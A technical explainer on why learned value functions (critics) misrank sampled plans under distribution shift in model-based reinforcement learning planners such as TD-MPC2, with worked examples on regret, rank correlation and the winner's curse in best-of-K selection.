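# Distribution shift when a learned value function ranks sampled plans

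## How a learned critic ranks sampled plans

Many robots and game-playing programs choose actions by planning. At each moment, a planner generates several possible plans, predicts how each would turn out, scores the predictions and acts on the best one. Predicting further ahead is harder and takes more computation, so many planners predict only a few steps and use a learned function, called the critic, to estimate how good the later outcomes would be. The critic learns from records of past behaviour, but the plans it scores often look unlike that behaviour, a mismatch known as distribution shift. Under distribution shift, the critic's ranking can be uninformative or favour plans that are worse than a random pick.

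### Values belong to a policy

The theory comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. At time $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$ (for a robot, its joint positions and velocities). The agent takes an action $a_t$, such as a set of motor torques. The environment then moves to a new state and pays a reward $r_t$, which is just a number. A policy $\pi$ is a rule, possibly a random one, that maps states to actions. The return is the total reward from some moment on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

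$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

Because both the environment and the policy can be random, value functions use the expected return. Lee (2026) gives the two standard versions in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when $\pi$ chooses every action. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from $s$ when the first action is $a$, whether or not $\pi$ would choose it, and $\pi$ chooses all later actions. Averaging $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions that $\pi$ takes in $s$ gives $V^\pi(s)$.

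The superscript specifies which policy acts afterwards, and an action has no defined value without it. Much of the trouble with critics starts with this dependence. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 now and leaves a robot balanced on one leg. From that position, a skilled policy would go on to collect 10, while a clumsy one would fall over and collect 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the action's correct value is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$ under the skilled policy and $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$ under the clumsy one.

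### Fitting the critic

Nobody knows the true $Q^\pi$ for a robot, so a neural network $Q_\theta$ approximates it. One way to train the network is to run the policy to the end of an episode, add up the rewards and fit the network to the totals. This works, but the totals are noisy and arrive only when the episode is over. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait by using a consistency property of values, the Bellman equation:

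$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s', a') \,\right], \qquad a' \sim \pi(s')$$

The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the action $\pi$ takes next. Each training step takes one recorded transition $(s, a, r, s')$, computes the target $y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\bar\theta}(s', \pi(s'))$ and moves $Q_\theta(s,a)$ slightly towards it. The bar marks a slowly updated copy of the network, which keeps the target from changing abruptly.

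Suppose the critic currently gives $Q_\theta(s,a) = 5$, the recorded reward was 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the critic values the next state and action at 6. The target is $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$, so the estimate should rise. Only the 1 came from the environment. The 6 is another estimate by the same critic, and training a value estimate towards a target that contains another one is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping lets the critic learn from single steps, including steps that some other policy took, but an error in the 6 carries over into the new estimate.

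The state, action, reward and next state used in the target come from the record, but the next action comes from $\pi$. If a different policy produced the record, the pair $(s', \pi(s'))$ may not appear in it, in which case the critic's output for that pair is an extrapolation.

### One planning step in TD-MPC2

TD-MPC2 is a good running example. Hansen, Su and Wang tested it on 104 simulated control tasks with a single set of hyperparameters (*TD-MPC2*, 2024). MPC stands for model predictive control, which optimises a short sequence of actions in a model, executes the first action, then starts over from the new state. The planner closely follows the one in an earlier system, TD-MPC (Hansen, Wang and Su, *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, 2022). *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) uses TD-MPC2's planner unchanged, including its default settings.

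TD-MPC2 learns five networks together. An encoder turns an observation into a compact vector $z$, the latent state. A dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and a reward network predicts the reward. The critic $Q$ estimates the return. The policy $\pi$ learns to output actions that the critic scores highly.

To score a candidate sequence of $H$ actions, the planner feeds them one after another through the dynamics network, adds up the predicted rewards and puts the critic's estimate on the end. In the form that Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give, the score is

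$$\text{score}(a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(z_h, a_h) \;+\; \gamma^H Q(z_H, \pi(z_H))$$

The sampler that produces the candidates is called MPPI, for model predictive path integral control. With the defaults in the preprint, *TD-MPC2* (2023), one decision goes like this:

1. The planner starts from a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution over three-step action sequences. Its mean is the previous decision's plan shifted forward by one step, and its spread starts out large.
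2. It draws candidates with a population size of 512. A further setting has 24 sequences come from the learned policy, so the policy supplies fewer than one candidate in twenty.
3. It scores every candidate with the formula above and keeps the 64 best.
4. It computes a new mean and spread from those 64, giving each a weight of $e^{0.5 \times \text{score}}$.
5. It repeats the sampling, scoring and refitting for six rounds in all, or eight when the action has 20 or more dimensions.
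6. It draws one action from the final distribution for the first step, executes it, observes the new state and plans again.

That comes to roughly three thousand scored sequences for each executed action. The weights grow exponentially with score, so a candidate that scores 2 points above another gets 2.7 times its weight, and one that scores 10 points above gets about 150 times. The critic's scores also determine where the next round samples, so candidates drift towards whatever it scores highly.

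The critic can supply most of a plan's score. *TD-MPC2* sets the discount from the episode length, which gives $\gamma = 0.99$ on the DMControl benchmark, a standard set of simulated bodies that must walk, run or balance. For a robot earning a steady reward of 1 per step, the discounted return is 100. The three planned steps account for 2.97 of it and the critic for the other 97.03. Ranking depends on the differences between candidates. Two candidates can differ in their first three rewards, but any later rewards affect the ranking only through the critic.

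A longer horizon depends less on the critic, but it makes good sequences harder to find. Chang and colleagues give a toy problem in which one action out of ten moves the agent along a chain and any other action makes success impossible. A thousand random sequences of length three include at least one correct sequence with probability 0.63. At length ten, the probability is about one in ten million, even with a perfect model and a perfect critic. Errors in the learned model also build up over longer rollouts. For these reasons, three-step horizons are common.

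Other planners vary this template. The simplest is best-of-K selection, which Lee calls random shooting. It draws $K$ candidates once, scores them and executes the top scorer, without refitting the sampling distribution. Setting $H = 0$ removes the model, and the critic ranks $K$ single actions by $Q(s,a)$. Like TD-MPC2, the cross-entropy method refits the distribution to the best candidates, but it weights them equally.

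Tree search suits problems with a small number of discrete actions, such as board games. It builds a tree of possible futures instead of sampling whole action sequences. In systems like MuZero, a learned value function scores the leaves, where the branches stop. Each path from the root to a leaf is a candidate plan, with rewards along the way and the critic's estimate at the end. The search passes these scores back up the tree to choose the first move.

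### Training data and candidates

The quality of the ranking depends on two distributions. The first is the distribution of states and actions in the critic's training data, which depends on the behaviour policy, meaning whatever chose the recorded actions. The second is the proposal distribution, from which the planner draws its candidates. A candidate is out-of-distribution when the critic has to score a state and action from a region where the training data are sparse or absent. In best-of-K selection over single actions, the unfamiliar part is the action. In TD-MPC2, the learned policy supplies the last action, so the unfamiliar part is mostly the state that the model predicts after three sampled actions.

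The two distributions differ even when the planner gathers its own training data, as in TD-MPC2, because the planner scores thousands of sequences and executes one action. The replay buffer, which stores up to a million past transitions for training, records only what followed that action. Its older entries also reflect planner behaviour that has since changed. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, model the buffer's behaviour policy as a weighted mixture of all the planner policies so far, where a planner policy is the behaviour that results when the planner chooses every action. Chang and colleagues compared selected actions at intervals of 1,000 time steps and found that the planner's choices shifted much more during training than the policy network's did.

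TD-MPC2 computes its critic's targets with the learned policy's next action. The planner's action would be ideal, but using it would require running the planner for every sample in every training batch, 256 times per update with default settings. The critic therefore estimates the value of the learned policy from data that the planner collected, and Lin and colleagues attribute the system's overestimation (value estimates above the returns actually obtained) to this mismatch. A plan's score is also an estimate of the return from following the plan for three steps and the learned policy from then on, which the agent never does because it replans after every step.

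The gap can be wider when the training data come from another source, such as human demonstrations, an older controller or the learned policy acting alone. In a small example, *Dream-MPC* (2026) applies a TD-MPC2 critic trained without the planner to episodes from BMPC, a much stronger descendant of TD-MPC2, on a task where a simulated dog has to run. The critic put the values far too low and gave nearly the same value to every episode. A critic that gives every candidate the same value cannot rank them, though low values alone would not harm a ranking. Repeating the test with a critic trained on the planner's data suggested that planning during training partly corrects such errors.

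### Measuring a ranking

Measuring how well a critic ranks plans requires a candidate pool (the $K$ candidates drawn at one state) and the true value of each candidate. In a simulator, an experimenter can get the true values by resetting to the same state, carrying out each candidate and then following a fixed policy to the end. The policy has to be stated because the values depend on it. Here is a made-up pool of four three-step plans, with the discount already included in the critic's term.

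| Plan | Predicted rewards | Critic's term | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The best candidate in the pool is A, worth 10, so even a perfectly accurate critic could not do better. Best-of-K selection picks C, which has the top score but is worth 4. Candidate regret is the difference, $10 - 4 = 6$.

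The random-choice control is the average true value in the pool, $(10 + 8 + 4 + 2)/4 = 6$, which is what a planner would get on average by choosing at random. Its regret is $10 - 6 = 4$. The critic did 2 points worse than this control on this pool. When a critic does worse than the control on average over many pools, its selection is anti-helpful.

Rank correlation compares the two orderings as a whole. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks, and it runs from $-1$ for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. *RACE* (2026) gives the formula for the related job of choosing among saved robot policies. With no ties among $K$ candidates, the correlation equals $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (K(K^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. In the example, the order is A, B, C, D by true value and C, A, B, D by score. The rank differences for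 A, B, C and D are 1, 1, 2 and 0, and their squares add up to 6, so the correlation is $1 - 36/60 = 0.4$.

So the critic has a positive rank correlation but still does worse than a random draw. It orders four of the six pairs correctly, but its one large error is on the candidate it ranks first, and choosing the highest-scored candidate tends to select such errors. Conversely, a critic that ranks the candidates A, D, C, B has a correlation of only 0.2 but zero regret. The two measures can disagree because correlation depends on the order of the whole pool, while regret depends only on the candidate chosen.

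*CriticJEPA* (2026) makes this precise by splitting the outcome of a selection into the best result available in the pool and the regret, which is the true value lost by choosing a different plan. The regret can't exceed the spread of the critic's errors across the pool. Write each score as the true value plus an error. The selected plan scored at least as high as the truly best one, so its error must exceed the best plan's error by at least the true value it lacks. In the example, the errors of C and A are $+6$ and $-1$, so the regret can be at most 7, and it is 6. Adding 50 to all four scores would change neither the selection nor the regret, so a critic can be badly wrong about returns in general and still rank well.

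Some papers also report the hit rate, the share of pools in which the selector finds the best candidate. For pools of eight with a single best candidate, chance is 12.5%. A selector can have a lower hit rate than another method and still have lower regret. *Reward Engine* (2026), which selects among outputs of AI agents that use software tools, compares its selector with a fixed rule of always taking the revised output. On one benchmark, the selector found a best candidate in 183 of 312 cases and the fixed rule in 206, but the selector had lower average regret because its misses scored closer to the best candidate. The difference in average score was small enough to be due to chance. When the two measures disagree, regret is the better measure of how much the planner loses by its choices.

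These numbers are hard to interpret without a random-choice control from the same pools. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (2026) uses fixed pools in which every true value is known exactly. A random pick from them has a regret of 0.570, so a critic with higher regret is worse than random choice. The best available candidate is just as important for comparison, because it shows how much ranking could improve the result. In one set of pools from the robot planning tests in *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), random choice succeeded 68.6% of the time and a perfect selector would have succeeded 72.9% of the time, so better ranking could have added only about 4 percentage points. In six states from the same tests, one of the scores picked no successful candidate at all, but random choice would have found only 1.06 successes there on average, too few to conclude that the score was worse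 than chance.

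## Why a critic misjudges plans from a different source

A critic can misrank plans from an unfamiliar source for three reasons. Its training data may not determine the values of those plans, so the network extrapolates. It may accurately estimate values for a policy weaker than the planner. Or it may have learned which states are good but not which action is best in a given state. A critic can have all three problems at once, but accurate values for the wrong policy do much less damage than extrapolated ones.

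### Values that the data do not determine

The simplest critic is a table with one entry for each state and action. Training changes only the entries for recorded pairs, so the entry for an unrecorded action keeps its starting value. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves that a table trained on a fixed set of records converges to the optimal values of a different environment, in which any unrecorded action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to that entry's starting value.

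A neural network uses the same weights for every input, so each update that fits a recorded state-action pair also changes the output for other pairs. The training loss doesn't measure the error this causes on pairs outside the data. The network may still generalise well close to the data, but far from it, two networks can fit the records equally well even if one values an untried action at 2 and the other values it at 200.

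When a critic overestimates an action's value, an agent that collects its own data can correct the error by trying the action and getting a poor result. An agent learning from a fixed dataset cannot make this correction, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as the core danger of learning from such data. Bootstrapping also spreads the error to recorded state-action pairs, because their training targets include extrapolated values.

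Fujimoto and colleagues call this extrapolation error, and they tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, two agents used the same algorithm and learned at the same time from the same million steps of data, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The other agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. Using data from an expert did not help. An agent given a million steps of it soon switched to actions the expert would not have taken, because its critic overrated them.

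Sparse data cause a milder version of the same problem. The training loss averages over the records, so common situations dominate it and the network can stay inaccurate in rare ones. Lin and colleagues argue that errors can persist in regions a planner never enters, even when the planner collects the training data itself.

### Accurate values for the wrong policy

Suppose two plans earn the same reward along the way but end in different states, A and B. $V^\pi$ is 5 at A and 3 at B. B might be the start of a narrow bridge that $\pi$ usually falls off but that the planner could cross by looking ahead, earning 9. A critic that predicts $V^\pi$ exactly would still rank the plan ending at A first. More data from $\pi$ wouldn't change this ranking, because both values are already correct for $\pi$.

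Language models can have this problem together with extrapolation. In guided decoding, a value function steers a model's word choices towards answers that earn a high reward. Ideally, it would estimate the value of each partial answer under the best possible policy. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) points out that existing methods train it on text from the unguided model instead. The value function therefore estimates how well the unguided model would finish the answer, and has seen few of the better answers that guidance should reach.

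A classic result, the policy improvement theorem, limits the harm. Let $\pi'$ be the policy that always takes the action with the highest exact $Q^\pi$. Then $\pi'$ does at least as well as $\pi$ from every state:

$$V^\pi(s) \;\le\; \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^\pi(s',a')\right] \;\le\; \dots \;\le\; V^{\pi'}(s)$$

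The first inequality holds because $V^\pi(s)$ is an average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions $\pi$ takes, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. So taking the top-valued action once and then following $\pi$ is at least as good as following $\pi$ throughout. The same argument applies at each later state, so replacing $\pi$'s actions with those of $\pi'$ one step at a time, until $\pi'$ chooses every action, never lowers the value.

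*Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni et al., 2018) extends the result to a planner that looks $h$ steps ahead, as TD-MPC2's does, provided that its model and the $V^\pi$ it adds at the end are both exact. Following $\pi$ for $h$ steps and then collecting $V^\pi$ gives $V^\pi$, so the best $h$-step plan scores at least that much. The planner never does worse than $\pi$, and it does better in at least one state unless $\pi$ was already optimal.

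In the example, the planner goes to A and earns at least 5, which is the most $\pi$ could expect from either state. Using the wrong policy's values makes the planner miss the 9 available from B, but it does at least as well as $\pi$. The choice can still look worse than a random one. If the planner would earn exactly 5 from A and 9 from B, picking a state at random and then following the planner earns 7 on average, compared with 5 for the critic's choice. If $\pi$ acts after the choice instead, the random pick averages 4 and the critic's choice earns 5. Whether the critic's selection is worse than random can therefore depend on which policy acts afterwards.

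The theorem requires exact values, and lookahead on an arbitrary approximate value function has no such guarantee (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). The theorem also takes the maximum over every possible action, while a sampler tries only some. For a deterministic policy, the proof only needs the maximum to be at least as good as $\pi$'s own action, so with exact values the guarantee still holds if the pool includes that action. *Data-driven Rollout for Deterministic Optimal Control* (Li, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar argument for a planner that knows a base policy's costs only at states on recorded trajectories. The planner assigns infinite cost to every other end state and still does no worse than the base policy from any recorded state.

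Poor candidates can break the guarantee even with a perfect critic. If $V^\pi$ is 5 and the pool holds actions worth 2, 3 and 4, the critic correctly ranks the 4 highest, and the planner does one point worse than $\pi$. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for avoiding this, based on the advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than $\pi$'s average choice. Selection does no worse than $\pi$ overall if the chosen actions have a non-negative advantage on average over the states that the selecting policy visits. Candidates drawn from $\pi$ always meet this condition when the critic is exact, because the best of $K$ draws is at least as good on average as a single draw. With such candidates, the planner can do worse than $\pi$ only if the critic or the model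 has an estimation error.

Values for a weaker policy can still be useful. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) estimated the value of the behaviour policy, then took a single improvement step that stayed close to the data. On a large portion of D4RL, a standard set of fixed-dataset tasks, this beat the published results of methods that re-estimate the values after each improvement. Those methods estimate values for the policy being improved, but from another policy's data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the high variance of such estimates, which repeated optimisation magnifies. They also suspect that the environments and behaviour policies happened to suit the one-step method, so the result may not carry over to every dataset.

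### Comparing actions in the same state

A critic's training data usually contain one action per state, because a robot almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed. The loss therefore trains the critic to predict differences between records from different states, but a planner has to compare several actions in the same state.

Differences in value between actions in the same state can be a tiny part of what the critic learns. Suppose average values vary between states with a standard deviation of 20, while the values of actions within a state vary with a standard deviation of 1. A critic that gives the correct average for each state and ignores the action explains $400/401$ of the variance, or 99.75%, but can't rank any two actions in the same state.

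A critic's average error is a poor guide to how well it ranks plans, because an error shared by all candidates cancels and only differences between their errors can change the order. If the errors on two candidates each have standard deviation $\sigma$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the difference between them has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. For example, if the errors are normally distributed with $\sigma = 10$ and the true values differ by 2, then at $\rho = 0.99$ this standard deviation is about 1.4 and the critic orders the pair correctly 92% of the time. At $\rho = 0$, it is about 14 and the critic is correct 56% of the time, although the average error is the same in both cases.

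The critic probably makes much the same error on candidates that lead to similar states, but not across a pool that mixes familiar and unfamiliar plans. Similar candidates can still be hard to rank because their true values are also close, so a small difference in error can decide the order.

*VinePPO* (2024) compared how well a value network fits returns with how well it ranks candidate steps, in a language model learning to solve math problems. The training algorithm, PPO, uses the network to estimate the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer. The network fit well by the usual standard, explaining 70–90% of the variance in returns. The experimenters then sampled five possible next steps from the same partial solution and estimated each one's true value by finishing the solution many times. For most of training, the network picked the best step at a rate close to chance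 (20%). The model had generated all five steps itself, so the ranking failed even without proposals from a different source.

Similar errors occur in robot critics. *RankQ* (2026) tested whether critics for a simulated cube-stacking task scored successful actions above altered versions, including noisy and random ones. The critic trained only with temporal-difference learning was the least accurate and improved most slowly. The most accurate critic had an extra training loss that enforced this ordering. The altered actions were probably also out-of-distribution, so the test doesn't separate the effect of missing comparisons from that of extrapolation. In *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, contrastive critics, which learn to match actions with goals, chose worse actions as the number of candidates grew.

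A critic that orders most pairs poorly can still be worth using. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, studied a language-model agent in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. They took pairs of actions from the same state and estimated each action's chance of success from three continuations. Among the 195 pairs whose estimates differed, the critic ordered only 57% correctly. The median gap between its values for the two actions was only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps, it ordered 71% correctly. It also correctly ordered 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none.

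Using the critic to choose among four of the agent's own candidate actions raised success to 70.4%, from 54.4% for a single sampled action. In this test the critic saw the real next state for each candidate, whereas a planner would have to predict it. The gain makes sense despite the 57%, since confusing two nearly equal actions has little effect on success. Three continuations also give only a rough estimate of success, so even a perfect critic would have disagreed with some of the labels.

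### One model, three sources of candidates

*CriticJEPA*, from November 2026, directly tested how much the source of the candidates matters. Its critic uses a world model to predict the outcome of an action sequence, then scores the sequence by the squared distance between that outcome and a goal, measured in the model's internal representation. Lower scores are better. This differs from the usual learned value function. The test compares predicted with actual distance at the end of a short movement, so it provides no evidence about values for the wrong policy.

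The task was Visual AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze using camera images and body sensors. The experimenters saved 300 states, 15 from each of 20 episodes, and kept one world model frozen. At each state they collected eight candidates from each of three sources:

- Recorded actions came from the training data, from moments when the robot was in a similar state.
- Learned proposals came from a generator that had learned, from the same recordings, which actions lead from a given state to a given goal.
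- Search outputs were the winners of eight separate gradient searches. Each search started from 100 random action sequences and adjusted them for up to 90 steps to reduce the predicted distance.

The experimenters then executed every candidate from the same saved simulator state. Optimism here is the actual distance to the goal minus the predicted distance, so a high value means the candidate ended much farther from the goal than the model predicted.

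| Candidates | Rank correlation | Best of eight chosen | Actual distance of chosen candidate | Mean optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |
| Search outputs | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |

The model ranked the search outputs about as accurately as chance (12.5%), but did not systematically favor the worse ones. The same frozen model ranked plans from the other two sources well above chance.

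An error of 17.4 shared by all eight candidates would cancel when they are ranked, so high optimism alone doesn't explain this. Either the errors varied too much between search outputs, or the outputs were so similar in true quality that the remaining differences in error affected the ranking. Both are plausible after a long search on the same score, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

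The critic ranked the recorded actions most accurately, but they gave the worst result because they matched the robot's current state and not its goal. The search outputs ended closer to the goal, even though the critic's choice among them was close to random. Learned proposals gave the best result because the plans were good and the critic's ranking of them was informative.

A second measurement tracked the gradient search on 720 states. The actual distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, reached 22.8 after 30 and rose to 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and optimism, the actual distance minus the predicted distance, nearly doubled from 8.6 to 16.7. A gradient step can lower the predicted distance by moving the robot closer to the goal or by finding actions for which the model underestimates the distance more. After the first few steps, the search mostly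 did the latter. Picking the best-scored of 100 learned proposals, with no gradient steps, gave an actual distance of 20.2 on the same states.

The full planner builds on this by generating proposals and using the frozen model to choose among them. It has three levels, and the upper two set subgoals for the lowest. Across three separately trained world models, long gradient search completed 67.6% of the standard maze episodes. Choosing among 100–200 proposals per level completed 78.7% with about one eightieth of the computation. A version with fewer proposals, five gradient steps and a penalty for moving away from the original proposal completed 89.1%. On 50 new maze tasks, the three methods completed 74.7%, 87.3% and 92.0%, respectively.

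With the world model from the ranking test, executing a single random proposal at each level solved 33.3% of tasks, while choosing the best-scored proposals solved 86.7%. The rank correlation was only around 0.28, but the planner chose from pools of far more than eight proposals and did so again every few steps. The benefit varied a lot between tasks. In a three-level version of Push-T, a block-pushing task, selection raised success only from 18.0% to 18.7%. In a cube-moving task, a single proposal already succeeded every time, so ranking could not improve the result.

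### The same question in two other world models

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, ran a similar test on two released models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, which also score plans by predicted distance to a goal. They executed 64 candidates from each of four sources in 144 episodes per task and used the simulator's own success test to measure the outcome. Their main measure divides the regret of the top-scored candidate by the regret of a random pick, so 0 is a perfect choice and 1 is no better than chance. These are the results for JEPA-WM, where the search is a small run of the cross-entropy method:

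| Task | Last search round | First search round | Recorded actions | Simple hand-built actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Push-T | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Wall | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| MetaWorld | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.99 | 0.25 |

On the first three tasks, the model ranked the planner's own final candidates least well, which agrees with the AntMaze result. Zhang and Li attribute this to repeated selection on one score, which leaves similar candidates whose remaining differences are the ones the score is worst at distinguishing. But recorded actions can also be hard to rank. On MetaWorld, where a robot arm has to reach past a wall, the top-scored recorded action had about twice the regret of a random pick. At least one recorded action succeeded in 26% of those episodes, but the model never ranked a successful one first. The paper doesn't explain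 this failure, and the result comes from one model.

To find the source of the errors, Zhang and Li replaced the predicted outcome with the one the robot actually reached and kept the same distance measure. On PointMaze, regret in the last search round fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so nearly all of it came from wrong predictions. On Push-T, it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, because the distance was a poor measure of progress even with a perfect prediction.

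A score can guide a search well even when its final ranking is uninformative. After a small search on PointMaze, the top-scored candidate succeeded in 56.2% of episodes and a random one from the same pool in 34.0%. After a search with about 28 times as many samples, the top-scored candidate succeeded in 75.7% and a random one in 76.9%. The score had guided the larger search to a much better pool, but it no longer helped choose among the candidates in it. That pool contained a successful plan in 91.7% of episodes, so better ranking could have helped. Zhang and Li trained two new scorers, one for PointMaze and one for Push-T, that ranked fixed sets of candidates more accurately than the original score, but neither raised the planner's success rate.

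## Why choosing the highest score can be worse than choosing at random

Best-of-K selection tends to pick plans that the critic overestimates, which does no harm if those plans are still good. Selection becomes worse than a random draw when the largest overestimates fall on poor plans. This can happen even if the critic's scores are correct on average and tend to rise with true value.

### Equal noise on every candidate

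Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error. The errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $e$, the same for every candidate. The true values also vary normally, with standard deviation $s$, so the scores have standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{s^2 + e^2}$. Let $\kappa_K$ be the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for $K=4$ and 1.77 for $K=16$. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give formulas for how far the top-scored candidate is ahead of the pool average:

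$$\text{lead in score} = \sigma\,\kappa_K, \qquad \text{lead in true value} = \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

The difference between the two leads is error. Here are some values for $s = 1$:

| $K$ | Noise $e$ | Lead in score | Lead in true value | Lead with a perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 16 | 3 | 5.60 | 0.56 | 1.77 |

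With 16 candidates and $e=1$, the highest-scoring one appears 2.50 better than average but is actually 1.25 better. Tripling the noise to $e=3$ more than doubles this apparent lead and cuts the real lead to 0.56. More noise shrinks the real lead towards zero but never makes it negative, and a larger pool always increases it. The real lead equals $\rho\, s\, \kappa_K$, where $\rho = s/\sigma$ is the correlation between scores and true values. In this model, a critic with a correlation of 0.4 therefore gets 40% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect critic would get.

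This overstatement is called the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. In a correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated its size for three options with equally spaced true values. It was largest when the options were worth the same, which is when the choice matters least. In that case, the estimate for the chosen option is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. At a spacing of one standard deviation, the overstatement falls to 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At a spacing of three, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

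Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept the version that scored best on a small test set. With 16 test questions, the winning rewrite's real lead over the average rewrite was 1% to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found a similar loss with scores that only mark an answer right or wrong. A small language model answered each of a set of school maths problems 32 times, and a checker chose among the answers. A single random answer was correct 20.9% of the time, and selection with a perfect checker raised this to 77.2%. Accuracy fell to 53.1% when 10% of the checker's verdicts were reversed at random, to 28.7% when 30% were reversed, and to 21.1% when half were reversed, which leaves no information in the verdicts. With a checker that looked only at the format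 of the answer, accuracy was 21.3%. Selection with useless scores was therefore about as accurate as a random choice, but not worse.

When the candidates' errors all come from the same distribution, normal or not, choosing the highest score does at least as well on average as choosing at random. If the worse of two candidates has the higher score, swapping their errors would give the better one the higher score. Both arrangements are equally likely, so the better candidate wins at least as often as the worse one.

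*Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) proves that no other rule beats choosing the highest score when true values come from one distribution and all errors come from the same normal distribution. It also gives a counterexample with errors that aren't normal. Each true value is $-1$ or $+1$ and each error is $-10$ or $+10$, with all four combinations equally likely. A plan that scores 9 must have a true value of $-1$, and a plan that scores $-9$ must have a true value of $+1$, so the plan with the lower score is better. Even here, taking the higher of two scores gives an average true value of 0.25, compared with 0 for a random pick.

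### Larger errors on unfamiliar candidates

The swapping argument fails when the critic is more accurate on some candidates than on others, as happens under distribution shift. Suppose half the candidates are familiar, each with a true value of 1, and the critic's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other half are unfamiliar, each with a true value of 0, and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 1.5. All errors are independent and normal with mean zero. A random choice then has an expected true value of 0.5.

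| $K$ | Average winning score | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.45 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 1.77 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 2.19 | 0.13 |

The winner's average true value is the probability that a familiar candidate wins. For $K=2$, this is the probability that one normal variable exceeds another, $\Phi(1/\sqrt{0.1^2 + 1.5^2}) = \Phi(0.665) = 0.75$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. For $K=16$, the best of the eight familiar candidates scores about 1.14, and it wins only if all eight unfamiliar candidates score less than that. Each does so with probability 0.777, so a familiar candidate wins with probability of about $0.777^8 \approx 0.13$.

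The usual checks would not reveal a problem with this critic. Its score for every candidate is correct on average. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar candidate, it ranks them correctly 75% of the time. Across familiar and unfamiliar candidates together, its scores have a correlation of 0.43 with true value. If all the scores were equally noisy, a critic with that correlation would achieve 43% of the possible improvement at any pool size. With this critic, choosing the highest score is better than choosing at random from up to four candidates, but worse with eight or more.

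The harm comes from the upper tail of the scores. An unfamiliar candidate scores above 1.5 about 16% of the time, while a familiar one would need an error of five standard deviations to do so. As the pool grows, the highest score rises further into a range that familiar candidates almost never reach. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives the same result for language models that answer a question many times and keep the answer a reward model scores highest. If the scores are normally distributed, wrong answers can be selected most of the time despite a lower average score, provided their scores vary enough. Whether extra samples help depends on whether right or wrong answers are more common in the extreme upper tail.

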